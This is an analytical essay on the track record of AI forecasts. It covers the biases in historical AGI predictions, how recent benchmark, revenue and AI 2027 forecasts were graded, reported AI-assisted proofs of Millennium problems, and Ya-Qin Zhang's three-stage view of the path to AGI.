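A bigger problem is that most of the predictions in the collection come from a few groups. Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later than the public statements did. People with a startling prediction are probably more likely to publish it.

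The same thing may have happened in the early years. The collection has six predictions from before 1980, and all six gave a shorter time to AI than the overall median of 30 years. The probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 64. Yet Michie's poll had about ten times as many people, and their median answer was 50 years. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components did jobs that no single component did. This is a fair description of a neural network, but Shannon gave no date, so he does not appear in a collection of dated predictions.

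### Why a list of failures is misleading

Suppose that in 1990, 2000 and 2010, a different group of thirty people predicts when human-level AI will arrive. In each group, ten people say 10 years, ten say 20 and ten say 30. If human-level AI has not arrived by 2026, all thirty predictions from 1990 have failed, along with twenty from 2000 and ten from 2010. Half of these sixty failures are 10-year predictions and only a sixth are 30-year ones, although people made equal numbers of each. Anyone who looked only at the failures would conclude that 10 years was the most common prediction.

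Armstrong and Sotala made a version of this mistake. They found that their 15 failed predictions had much the same spread of waiting times as the whole collection, and concluded that newer predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. If people's habits had stayed the same, the failed predictions should have had shorter waiting times than the rest, as in the example above. The match suggests that people's habits had changed.

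A better test compares all older predictions with all newer ones, whether or not they have failed. AI Impacts compared predictions made before and after 2000 and found them similar. The share of people who expected AI within any given number of years never differed between the two groups by more than about 15 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Armstrong and Sotala may therefore have been right that newer predictions resemble older ones, but their comparison did not show it.

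Until AGI arrives, people can identify only the wrong predictions that were too early. If it arrives in 2035, a prediction of 2100 will have been off by 65 years and a prediction of 2020 by only 15, but in 2026 only the 2020 prediction is known to be wrong.

The 15 failed predictions are also not independent. They were all about the same event, and all were wrong because human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, whereas a weather forecaster who is wrong on 15 days is wrong about 15 different events.

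### "They were always wrong, so they are wrong now"

The record is a good reason to distrust a predicted date that comes with no argument. Armstrong and Sotala explain that experts develop good judgement when they quickly find out whether they were right, and people who make long-range predictions about AI rarely get such quick feedback. They add that people can often estimate how long steady work will take, but nobody knows how to predict when new insights will come. A prediction based only on growing computing power assumes that no new insights are needed, and many predictors never defended that assumption.

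Even a careful study of old forecasts may not help much. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at long-range forecasts on many subjects and found that they were often too vague to judge for accuracy.

People keep predicting that human-level AI is a similar number of years away, but this is weaker evidence against them than it seems. Someone who thinks it has a 3% chance of arriving each year will always give it even odds of arriving within about 23 years, because 0.97^23 is about 0.5. She could have said so in 1960 and again in 1990 without contradicting herself. But if the chance really had been 3% a year since 1950, human-level AI would have had only a 10% chance of not arriving by 2026, so she should have lowered her estimate as the years passed.

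A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows by how much. Suppose a person knows nothing about the yearly chance of success, so that she considers every value from 0 to 100% equally plausible. After *n* years without success, she should believe that

P(success within the next *m* years) = *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

AI research became a field in 1956 and has gone 70 years without producing human-level AI. Given that record, the formula puts the chance of human-level AI at 5% by 2030 and 25% by 2050. LEAP's experts give AGI about a 40% chance by 2050, which requires some evidence beyond this record. A forecast of even odds by 2030 requires a great deal more.

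These numbers depend heavily on the starting assumption. The rule gives a 50% chance of success in the very first year, which is absurdly high for 1956. If the person had started at 1 in 300 instead, the same kind of calculation would give only 6% by 2050. The past failures do not show which starting point is right, and neither calculation accounts for what AI systems can now do. Someone who says that AGI is far off because earlier predictions failed is relying on a starting assumption that those failures do not support.

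Computer chess is a useful comparison. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and in 1970 Darrach wrote that a program called Mac Hack would probably beat the masters in four or five. Both were wrong, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year earlier, a sceptic could have pointed out that people had been making this prediction for forty years. That argument would have been just as convincing in 1996 as in 1970, because it took no account of how well computers played.

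The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a better kind of argument in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, where he explained why he thought the AI methods of the time would not lead to human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak, but after reading it he judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) also analyses Dreyfus's criticism as one of five famous predictions.

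Dreyfus mainly criticised programs that followed rules written by hand. Current systems learn from data, so his conclusions do not automatically apply to them. A sceptic now has to identify something these systems cannot learn, or will take a long time to learn, as LeCun does with the physical world and Karpathy with continual learning.

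## How accurate have recent forecasts of AI progress been?

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, but the same forecasters also predict test scores, company revenues and the effects of AI on jobs, and some of those predictions can now be checked. Over the past two years, AI improved at mathematics and programming faster than most forecasters expected. But most of the best-known predictions that AI would replace or outdo people by a particular year were too early.

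### Tests of mathematics and programming

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews a forecasting tournament the institute held between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Both groups thought it unlikely that an AI system would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The superforecasters thought it less likely than the AI experts did.

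In July 2025, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six Olympiad problems perfectly. It scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the gold threshold, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

A single unlikely event helps us choose between forecasters, though it doesn't prove that any of them was wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and another gives it 20%. If the event happens, anyone who trusted them equally beforehand should now think the second is four times as likely as the first to have had the right view of it.

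Across all subjects, the superforecasters and specialists in the tournament were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that only 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. Those questions ranged from bioweapons to carbon capture, so the superforecasters could do worse on AI questions than the specialists and still match them overall.

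The expert panel LEAP has produced more recent forecasts. Todd, who joined it in August 2025, was more optimistic than most of the panel about FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. He expected the best AI system to solve 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best system had solved 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, the best system passed his forecast a year early.

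| What people forecast | Who | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most LEAP panellists | 4% | 5.7% |
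| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

LEAP's forecasts of the time horizon suggest that forecasters went wrong by relying on an outdated trend. Lee reports that the horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey began in April 2026. To reach the forecast 3.4 hours by the end of December, it would have to double about once every seven months. That was the rate in METR's original trend, but progress had already become faster. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 6 hours by the end of the year, as Todd forecast.

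Not every group underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey with a median forecast of 40% for the FrontierMath score by the end of 2025. The result was 40.7%. The respondents were also close on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, where they forecast 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their forecast for Cybench, a test of computer security, was 20 percentage points too low.

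These respondents did surprisingly well on FrontierMath. Todd was more optimistic than most of LEAP, yet his forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than theirs for the end of 2025. The respondents may have paid more attention to the newest models. When they answered, OpenAI's new o3 model had scored 24%, but the best score without it was 2%, so anyone who ignored o3 would have started from far too low a number.

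### A famous open problem in mathematics

AI researchers' forecasts were least accurate for pure mathematics. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054, but 21 months after they were surveyed, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a solution to another. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

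The announcements do not strictly prove the researchers wrong, because a median of 2054 does not rule out 2026. But people who expect something to take about thirty years usually think it is unlikely to happen in the first two years.

OpenAI's result is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. OpenAI claims to have settled two of the prize-givers' versions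 of the problem, C and D, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem*. Both versions allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

The Lean code compiled, so the computer found no gap in the logic. Mathematicians generally believe the proof is correct for that reason, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), although several found the 166-page paper almost unreadable.

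If the code compiles, Lean has confirmed that it proves the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to confirm that this statement is the real problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains. In early December, people had still not checked OpenAI's proof to the same level of confidence as the Riemann proof, according to UA.News' *Інститут Клея не вирішив, чи дати $1 млн за розв’язання гіпотези Рімана*, which relays a BBC report.

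On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a separate Navier–Stokes paper, which argues that a singularity can form with no outside force. When Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported on it, Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released the numerical certificate that the proof depends on, and nobody outside their team had checked the claim.

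On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture of 1859 concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and those points determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. The proof has gone through far more checks than either Navier–Stokes result:

- The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. They used several independent checking programs, and two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).
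- Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis. Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement and not an easier one.
- Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports. Alpöge had therefore not slipped in an unproven assumption.
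- Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

The first version had about 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000, according to thezvi. Even so, no one fully understood the argument in early December, and Alpöge says he had not mastered the parts Claude worked out.

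The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each Millennium problem, has awarded no prize for any of these claimed proofs. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes* (2026). The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, called the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but wrote only of "claims" that someone had settled Navier–Stokes, and it left the rules unchanged. Even a perfect proof could not have won a prize yet, so the lack of prizes is little evidence of whether the proofs are correct.

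Whether AI has solved a famous problem also depends on how much human help is allowed. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude supplied key steps near the end. OpenAI's agents worked more independently, but they started from a field where mathematicians already expected a solution soon. Buckmaster told NPR he believed OpenAI had been tipped off about his and Alpöge's approach. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. The September result therefore fits the survey question better, but the November one is more certain to be correct. On any reasonable reading of the question, AI reached the milestone decades before the median respondent expected.

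### Who came closest?

In October 2026, Todd compared how well different groups had forecast AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company heads had slightly overestimated it. His rule of thumb is that when company heads said something would happen in six months, it usually happened in six to 18 months.

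"Slightly" understates the gap, because 18 months is three times as long as six. Applying the same rule to Hassabis's October forecast of AGI in two to three years would give a date between 2028 and 2035, a range too wide to be much use for planning. Todd also drew the rule from predictions about the next few months, which may be much easier than predicting AGI.

Todd also scored his own forecasts. In a March 2025 article, he argued there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks he was too cautious. About three of the article's numbers were on track, and three or four were too low. He also scored five of his forecasts for LEAP, of which three were within the ranges he had given and two were far too slow.

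He gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, so he often assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a system at 10% should next reach about 20%, not 12%. A score that doubles at each step goes from 10% to 80% in three steps, while one that gains two points at each step needs 35. (The doubling has to slow down near 100%, of course.)

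Todd graded the forecasts in October, although many were for the end of 2026. A forecast that a score will reach 32% by December can be marked too slow in June if the score has already reached 40%, but it can't be marked too fast until the year ends. Early grading therefore finds more slow forecasts than fast ones. The misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro still count, but the overall record may look more one-sided than it is. For example, Todd's own forecast that the leading AI companies would earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 was still open and may turn out to be too high.

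### How close was *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* is an unusually good test of forecasting accuracy because it describes events month by month. The AI Futures Project first graded the scenario on its predictions for 2025, and estimated that real progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted. In its August 2026 update, the estimate was 70% to 90%. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

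These percentages imply a fairly modest delay. The scenario came out in April 2025. If it placed an event in October 2027, progress at a steady 90% of the scenario's pace would move the event to January 2028, and 70% would move it to November 2028. The earlier estimate of 65% would move it to about February 2029. The authors' median forecast was already later than the scenario's dates, so they expected some delay.

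The individual predictions varied in accuracy, which a single percentage doesn't show. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The revenue forecast was therefore too low, even though many readers had found the scenario wildly aggressive.

The authors graded their own work and have an interest in a good result. The scenario's first 18 months also mostly continue trends that were visible when they wrote it, while its later events are harder to predict because they depend on AI speeding up AI research by a large factor. A good score so far is weak evidence about those later events.

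### Predictions that were too fast

The results are very different at AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades the "loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 predictions and judged four of those five wrong. The one it judged correct was the Olympiad gold medal, which it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had bet on it against Paul Christiano.

The oldest of the recent failed forecasts is from 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage.

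Following Hinton's advice would have been a poor career choice. But he made two claims, one about how well machines would read scans and one about whether hospitals would still need people, and the number of radiologists is evidence only about the second. Even if software could read many scans better than a person, hospitals might still hire more radiologists, because radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

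The other three predictions were for 2025. Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of that year, which hardly anyone thinks happened. Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code, and Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce. The ledger lists both as misses, but those verdicts depend on how the predictions are interpreted. Amodei's figure could refer to code at his own company, which uses its own tools heavily, or to all the code in the world, and the first could reach 90% years before the second. Altman had hedged, writing that the first agents "may" join the workforce in 2025. If giving an agent some programming work at a company counts as joining the workforce, he was arguably right.

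Setting a number in advance avoids this kind of argument. Benaich's *State of AI Report* makes about ten predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next edition. Lee reports that two of the ten predictions from 2025 were right, five were partly right and three were wrong. If a prediction has several conditions, all of them count.

One of the report's failed predictions was that AI agents would account for more than 5% of large retailers' online sales and for $5 billion of advertising. Neither happened. People did begin to shop through agents, so Benaich could easily have claimed success if the prediction had included no figures. In late 2026 thezvi reported that these sales had grown 80-fold in three months from a tiny base, so the prediction may have been early rather than completely wrong.

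The prediction that AI would make a scientific discovery got only partial credit, because people did not agree that any system had worked independently from start to finish.

The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018, counting 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. With half a point for each partly right answer, that is 57%, compared with 45% for the latest ten. Ten predictions are too few to show that Benaich is getting worse. The percentages are also hard to interpret, because a forecaster who makes only safe predictions can get nearly all of them right, and bold predictions can be useful even if most of them fail.

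### Why tests moved faster than jobs

The same pattern appeared in an older Metaculus contest with cash prizes. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. They overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

One likely reason is that developers can work directly on a benchmark, while real work is messier, as Naam argues. Even when a system can do most of a job, an employer has to reorganise the rest around it and decide who is responsible when it fails.

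The accuracy of economic forecasts depended on the measure, however. AI companies' revenue and the share of work tasks that people do with AI's help both grew faster than superforecasters expected. Forecasters were about right on employment and the size of the economy. Most expected no large effects by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. Revenue could grow this fast without a large effect on the economy because $100 billion is a huge sum for two young companies but only about a thousandth of the world economy. The forecasts that put visible changes to the workforce too early came mainly from well-known individuals, such as Hinton and Altman, and not from the panels.

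This makes it harder to describe either side as simply optimistic or pessimistic about AI. A forecaster can underestimate what AI systems will be able to do and also overestimate how quickly that will change employment. For example, someone who predicts that machines will not do a task for ten years, but that the job will disappear once they can, may be wrong about both.

### Choosing which forecasts to grade

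Todd and AI Forecast Ledger reach nearly opposite verdicts on the same period, mainly because they grade different kinds of forecasts. Todd mostly uses numerical forecasts from a panel that has to answer every question, while the ledger collects predictions that got attention. A prediction that AI will soon replace a profession gets far more attention than one that it will score 23% on a programming test, so a list of the most prominent predictions will include many that expected progress to be faster than it was.

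Assessments of AI researchers' forecasts have differed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored AI Impacts' 2016 survey on its 32 specific milestones and concluded that the researchers had been "just right" overall. Of those milestones, AI had by then begun to write school essays, but it still could not fold laundry or play the video game *Angry Birds* at the required level. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who helped to write a review of the same period, concluded that language models had surprised researchers, superforecasters and most other people in 2022 and 2023.

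Both conclusions can be correct. If researchers predict dates that are five years too late for half of the milestones and five years too early for the other half, their average error is zero, but every date is wrong. For someone who wants to know when AI will do a particular thing, the size of the errors matters more than their average.

People are also too sure of their numbers. Carlini's *Forecasting AI 2025 update* describes asking readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no single result could fall inside more than half of them. Since 90% of the ranges should contain the right answer, Carlini could tell years before the contest that his readers were overconfident. He found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people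 who expected AGI soon and among those who did not.

A forecast can also come true without showing much about AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who expected one or more AI companies to claim, probably in 2026 or 2027, that they had created AGI. Executives at OpenAI and Nvidia made that claim in 2026. Roose was right about what companies would say, but their claims do not settle whether AGI exists.

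### Do these scores say anything about AGI dates?

A forecaster who is usually too slow about benchmarks may be too slow about AGI as well, but how much she should change her date depends on why she was wrong. Imagine that in 2025 she expected AI to master a hard mathematics benchmark in five years and to reach AGI in 25. AI then masters the benchmark in one year. She could respond in several ways:

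- If she thinks that AI is simply improving five times as fast as she assumed, she should divide the whole wait by five and expect AGI in 2030.
- If she thinks that AI made a single unexpected jump, she should take four years off and expect AGI in 2046.
- If she thinks that the benchmark turned out to be easier than it looked, or less related to general ability, she can keep her date of 2050.

She cannot tell from the benchmark result alone which of these explanations is right, but progress on other kinds of work can help. If AI is also improving faster than she expected at long projects, learning on the job and tasks that are hard to mark, the first explanation becomes more plausible. If only its progress in mathematics and programming has surprised her, the third becomes more plausible.

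Most of the large surprises so far have been in those two fields. Reasoning models helped with the Olympiad medal, FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Millennium problems, so these are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Revenue is more independent evidence because customers pay for many kinds of work, though programming is a large part of it.

Superforecasters and experts tied overall in the 2022 tournament, which gives no reason to prefer either group's AGI dates. On AI questions alone, the experts have done better. But the superforecasters gave the earlier AGI date in LEAP's latest survey, so their mistakes on benchmarks have not made them more sceptical about AGI than the experts are.

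The mathematical proofs raise more serious doubts about the forecasts in AI Impacts' survey. The researchers surveyed expected HLMI to come before a famous proof, but AI now appears to have produced the proof first, while it still cannot do many ordinary jobs. They were wrong about the order as well as the date, so they probably could not reliably predict which abilities AI would gain together. That is a reason to doubt their date of 2042, which could be too early or too late. General ability may be closer than they thought, because AI did a very hard task so early, or proving theorems may depend much less on general ability than they assumed.

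## What is the view that AI moves from information to physical to biological intelligence?

Ya-Qin Zhang expects AI to reach general intelligence in three stages, first information, then physical, then biological. He thinks the stages will take 15 to 20 years in all, which puts AGI at around 2040 or later, roughly ten years after the dates most company heads give.

Zhang holds a chair at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he founded the Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). He previously worked at Microsoft. In 2023 he helped start a series of international meetings on AI safety with Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). He also has a professional interest in the later stages of his scheme. In an undated text for Tsinghua AIR, apparently from 2024, he names robots and driverless cars as one of the institute's three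 research priorities and medical AI, including drug discovery, as another.

### Three overlapping deadlines

Zhang set out the scheme on 6 June 2024 in a short paper, *人工智能发展的一些观点* (2024) ("Some Views on the Development of AI"). He predicts AGI within 15 to 20 years and says it will pass a "new Turing test" in each of three areas:

- **0 to 5 years:** information intelligence, which means understanding and producing language, images, sound and video.
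- **0 to 10 years:** physical intelligence, which means understanding the physical world and acting in it.
- **0 to 20 years:** biological intelligence, which covers the human body, brain-computer interfaces, living things, drugs and the life sciences.

All three periods start at zero, so they are deadlines for finishing each stage. Work on all the stages can go on at once, and read literally, the periods mean the stages could finish in a different order. If each stage were equally likely to finish at any moment in its period, independently of the others, AI would reach human level in Zhang's order only about 52% of the time. Physical intelligence would come before information intelligence 25% of the time.

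If AGI requires all three stages and takes at least 15 years, then at least one stage must also take that long. Information and physical intelligence should both be achieved within 10 years, so the slower stage must be biological intelligence.

Zhang described the stages more clearly as a sequence in a March 2025 interview with the Chinese newspaper Global Times (Chen, *中国工程院院士张亚勤在博鳌接受《环球时报》专访*). He said the first would take about 5 years, the second about 10 and the third 15 to 20. Later that year, in a foreword for a Chinese science journal, *抓住人工智能大机遇* (2025) ("Seizing the Great Opportunity of AI"), he expected robots to approach or match human dexterity around 2035. In June 2026 he told the business news service Yicai that physical AI was about five years from its "ChatGPT moment" (Ge, 2026, *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says*).

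| When he said it | Information | Physical | Biological | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | By 2029 | By 2034 | By 2044 | 2039 to 2044 |
| March 2025 | About 2030 | About 2035 | 2040 to 2045 | 2040 to 2045 |
| Late 2025 | No date | Near-human or human dexterity about 2035 | Major advances within ten years | No date |
| June 2026 | No date | "ChatGPT moment" about 2031 | Later than physical | No date |

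The dates for AGI moved by a year between the first two versions, mostly because of rounding, when Zhang repeated "15 to 20 years" nine months later. The change from "0 to 5 years" to "about 5 years" matters more. The middle of the original period for information intelligence was the end of 2026, and Zhang's 2025 forecast is more than three years later. For physical intelligence, the middle was mid-2029, and the 2025 forecast is nearly six years later. "Within five years" and "in about five years" are different forecasts, but people often use them interchangeably, so Zhang may not have meant to change anything.

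It is unclear whether Zhang moved the physical stage earlier in the 2026 interview. In the undated text, he calls ChatGPT the first system to pass the Turing test. If a ChatGPT moment for robots means passing the equivalent test, he now expects the physical stage to finish around 2031, four years earlier than he said in 2025. But ChatGPT made many mistakes when it came out, and a robot could cause the same excitement while still making many mistakes. Ge describes the moment as a breakthrough and doesn't mention human-level ability, so it seems more likely to mean an exciting but unreliable robot than the end of the physical stage.

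Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, uses the same phrase more specifically, to mean the point when robots can adapt to most unfamiliar places and do most practical tasks from spoken or written instructions. He thinks this could happen as early as 2027, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robots’ ‘ChatGPT moment’ could come by 2027* (2026).

### Two meanings of "biological intelligence"

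Zhang uses "biological intelligence" for two different things. One is AI for the life sciences, such as a model that suggests a molecule for a new drug. The model runs on an ordinary computer and produces information, but people still have to test the drug in a laboratory and in patients. The other is AI joined to a living body. For example, a device might record signals from a paralysed person's brain while a model works out the intended movement and directs an artificial hand to make it.

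These could arrive many years apart, and Zhang's emphasis has changed between versions. In the March 2025 interview, he described the whole stage in terms of brain-computer interfaces. The foreword from later that year omits them and covers precision medicine, drug discovery and faster basic research, including in mathematics and physics. In June 2026 he mentioned both, and described work on models of cells and proteins that might lead to a single model for all the life sciences.

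The dates are inconsistent too. In the undated text, Zhang says that within ten years people will play the piano by controlling a machine with their brain waves, and that artificial limbs will write, pour coffee and shake hands just like natural ones. He expects these products to be in everyday use by then. That would be about 2034, the same as his deadline for physical intelligence and ten years before his deadline for biological intelligence. In the same text he puts a full merger of human and machine life 50 to 100 years away, well beyond the third stage. So whether the biological stage comes last depends partly on which achievement he means.

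Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, describe three main routes to general AI in China: ordinary machine learning, AI modelled on the brain, and brain-computer interfaces. All three appear in the government's 2017 AI plan. They also point out that the usual Chinese term means "general artificial intelligence", which suggests AI with broad uses and need not imply a copy of human intelligence, so a device that strengthens a human mind could more easily count. But they treat the interfaces as an alternative route to general AI that could succeed before the others, whereas Zhang makes them part of the last stage.

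### Does his definition of AGI need a third stage?

In the Global Times interview, Zhang defined AGI as AI that outperforms the vast majority of people at the vast majority of tasks. He put that majority at more than 95%, apparently of both people and tasks. Desk work alone would not meet this definition, which gives him a good reason to include physical intelligence.

Zhang's definition gives him much less reason to include biology. People don't connect language models to nerves themselves, so an AI system can outperform people at 95% of human tasks without doing it. Designing drugs is a human task, but most people have no idea how to do it, so an AI system that did it badly would still beat 95% of them. If Zhang means 95% of drug designers, the standard is much higher, but drug design is only one task among thousands, and a system can fail at one in twenty and still meet the definition.

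By his own definition, AGI should arrive at about the end of the physical stage, around 2035, but he predicts it for 2040 to 2045. He could defend the later date by arguing that biological research makes up more of human work than it appears to, or that the last few physical tasks will take much longer than the rest, but he makes neither argument.

Zhang's date for AGI is much later than Hassabis's or Altman's, but much of the gap comes from what he includes in AGI. He isn't a sceptic in the way that LeCun is, since he expects AI to understand and produce language, pictures and video at human level by about 2030. His first stage is not equivalent to the AGI that LEAP asks about, though, because a system can hold a conversation and make a film as well as a person can and still be unable to do an accountant's job for a month.

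### A test without rules

Zhang doesn't explain how the new Turing test would work. Unlike Turing, he gives no time limit or pass mark, and he doesn't say how the new test differs from the one he thinks ChatGPT passed.

He gives rough criteria only for driverless cars, which he expects to be the first physical systems to pass. They must be at least ten times as safe as human drivers, and must drive naturally and to their passengers' liking, like someone with years of experience. These aims are sensible, but they do not amount to an imitation game, because an observer who watched for long enough could easily tell a car with a tenth of the usual number of accidents from a human driver.

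It is even less clear what the test would be in biology. A judge could watch videos of an artificial hand and a natural hand pouring coffee, and try to say which is which. But the person wearing the artificial hand still decides what to do, so the test would measure the device and its wearer together. A model that predicts how a protein folds has no human performance to imitate, because nobody can predict the fold by looking at the protein's chemical sequence.

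Without rules for judging it, people could argue about whether the first stage is already complete. Language models pass five-minute Turing tests, and image generators regularly fool people. A stricter test could require a system to follow a three-hour film or hold a conversation over several weeks. Until someone decides which of these tests Zhang meant, nobody can show that his 2029 deadline was missed.

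### Why Zhang expects these stages

In his 2024 paper, Zhang calls tokens and scaling the core elements of large models. A token is a small piece of data that a computer represents as a number. A language model splits text into words or parts of words, and developers can do much the same with patches of an image, readings from a car's laser scanner or stretches of DNA. Once these are sequences of tokens, a similar network can learn from any of them. This is a reason to think success with language could carry over to robots and cells. If anything, it suggests that the stages should come close together, and it does not explain why one should take 5 years and another 20.

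Zhang's discussion of driving contains a better argument for the order. Developers have too few recordings of rare and dangerous traffic situations, and he thinks generative AI can produce realistic artificial ones. Large models may also give a car some common sense about events it has never encountered. If so, information intelligence helps build physical intelligence, so it makes sense for it to come first. He doesn't make a similar argument about biology.

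Like Amodei, Zhang expected models to keep improving as they grew and were trained on more data, and in 2024 he presented this as a law. By late 2025 he thought the gains from scaling up initial training were levelling off, and that progress now came from letting models compute for longer before answering and from building agents. He still expected human-level robots in about 2035, although one of his main reasons had changed.

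The 2025 foreword also includes numbers that support less than they seem to. Zhang writes that the cost of running a model falls to a tenth each year, while the computing power that agents need grows tenfold. He presents this as AI becoming both cheaper and better, but an agent that needs ten times as much computing at a tenth of the price costs the same to run. He also says that AI's accuracy on complex tasks has passed the key threshold of 50%. This looks like a misreading of METR's time horizon, because METR chose the 50% level rather than measuring it.

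Zhang's third reason, which is almost a condition, is that new algorithms may replace today's within five years, by mid-2029. (He writes "will" in the paper's heading but "may" in the text below it.) He thinks today's algorithms are too inefficient. Those he names are the transformer, the network design behind most language models; diffusion, which creates an image by gradually removing noise; and autoregression, which produces a sequence one piece at a time. His possible replacements include world models, reinforcement learning and "DNA memory", which he does not explain.

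Wang Zhongyuan, president of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), gives a more concrete description of what might come next, a change from predicting the next word to predicting the next state of the world, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. A model trained this way would learn, for example, that a glass pushed off a table falls, and a robot could use that to choose its movements.

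Zhang argues that AI needs new algorithms by comparing it with the brain, which has 86 billion neurons and runs on about 20 watts. In the undated text he estimates that large models are at least 1,000 times less efficient. The 2024 paper calls for a hundredfold improvement, which by his estimate would still leave them at least ten times less efficient than a brain. But low efficiency doesn't rule out high ability, since a data centre can use a thousand times as much power as a mathematician and still prove a theorem that she can't. The comparison is more relevant to robots, which have to carry their own batteries.

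If the later stages depend on new algorithms, Zhang's dates are less secure than they look, because nobody knows how to predict new insights. Armstrong and Sotala made the same objection to earlier predictions. Zhang doesn't say which stages could go ahead with current methods, so readers can't work out how much a delay in finding new algorithms would matter.

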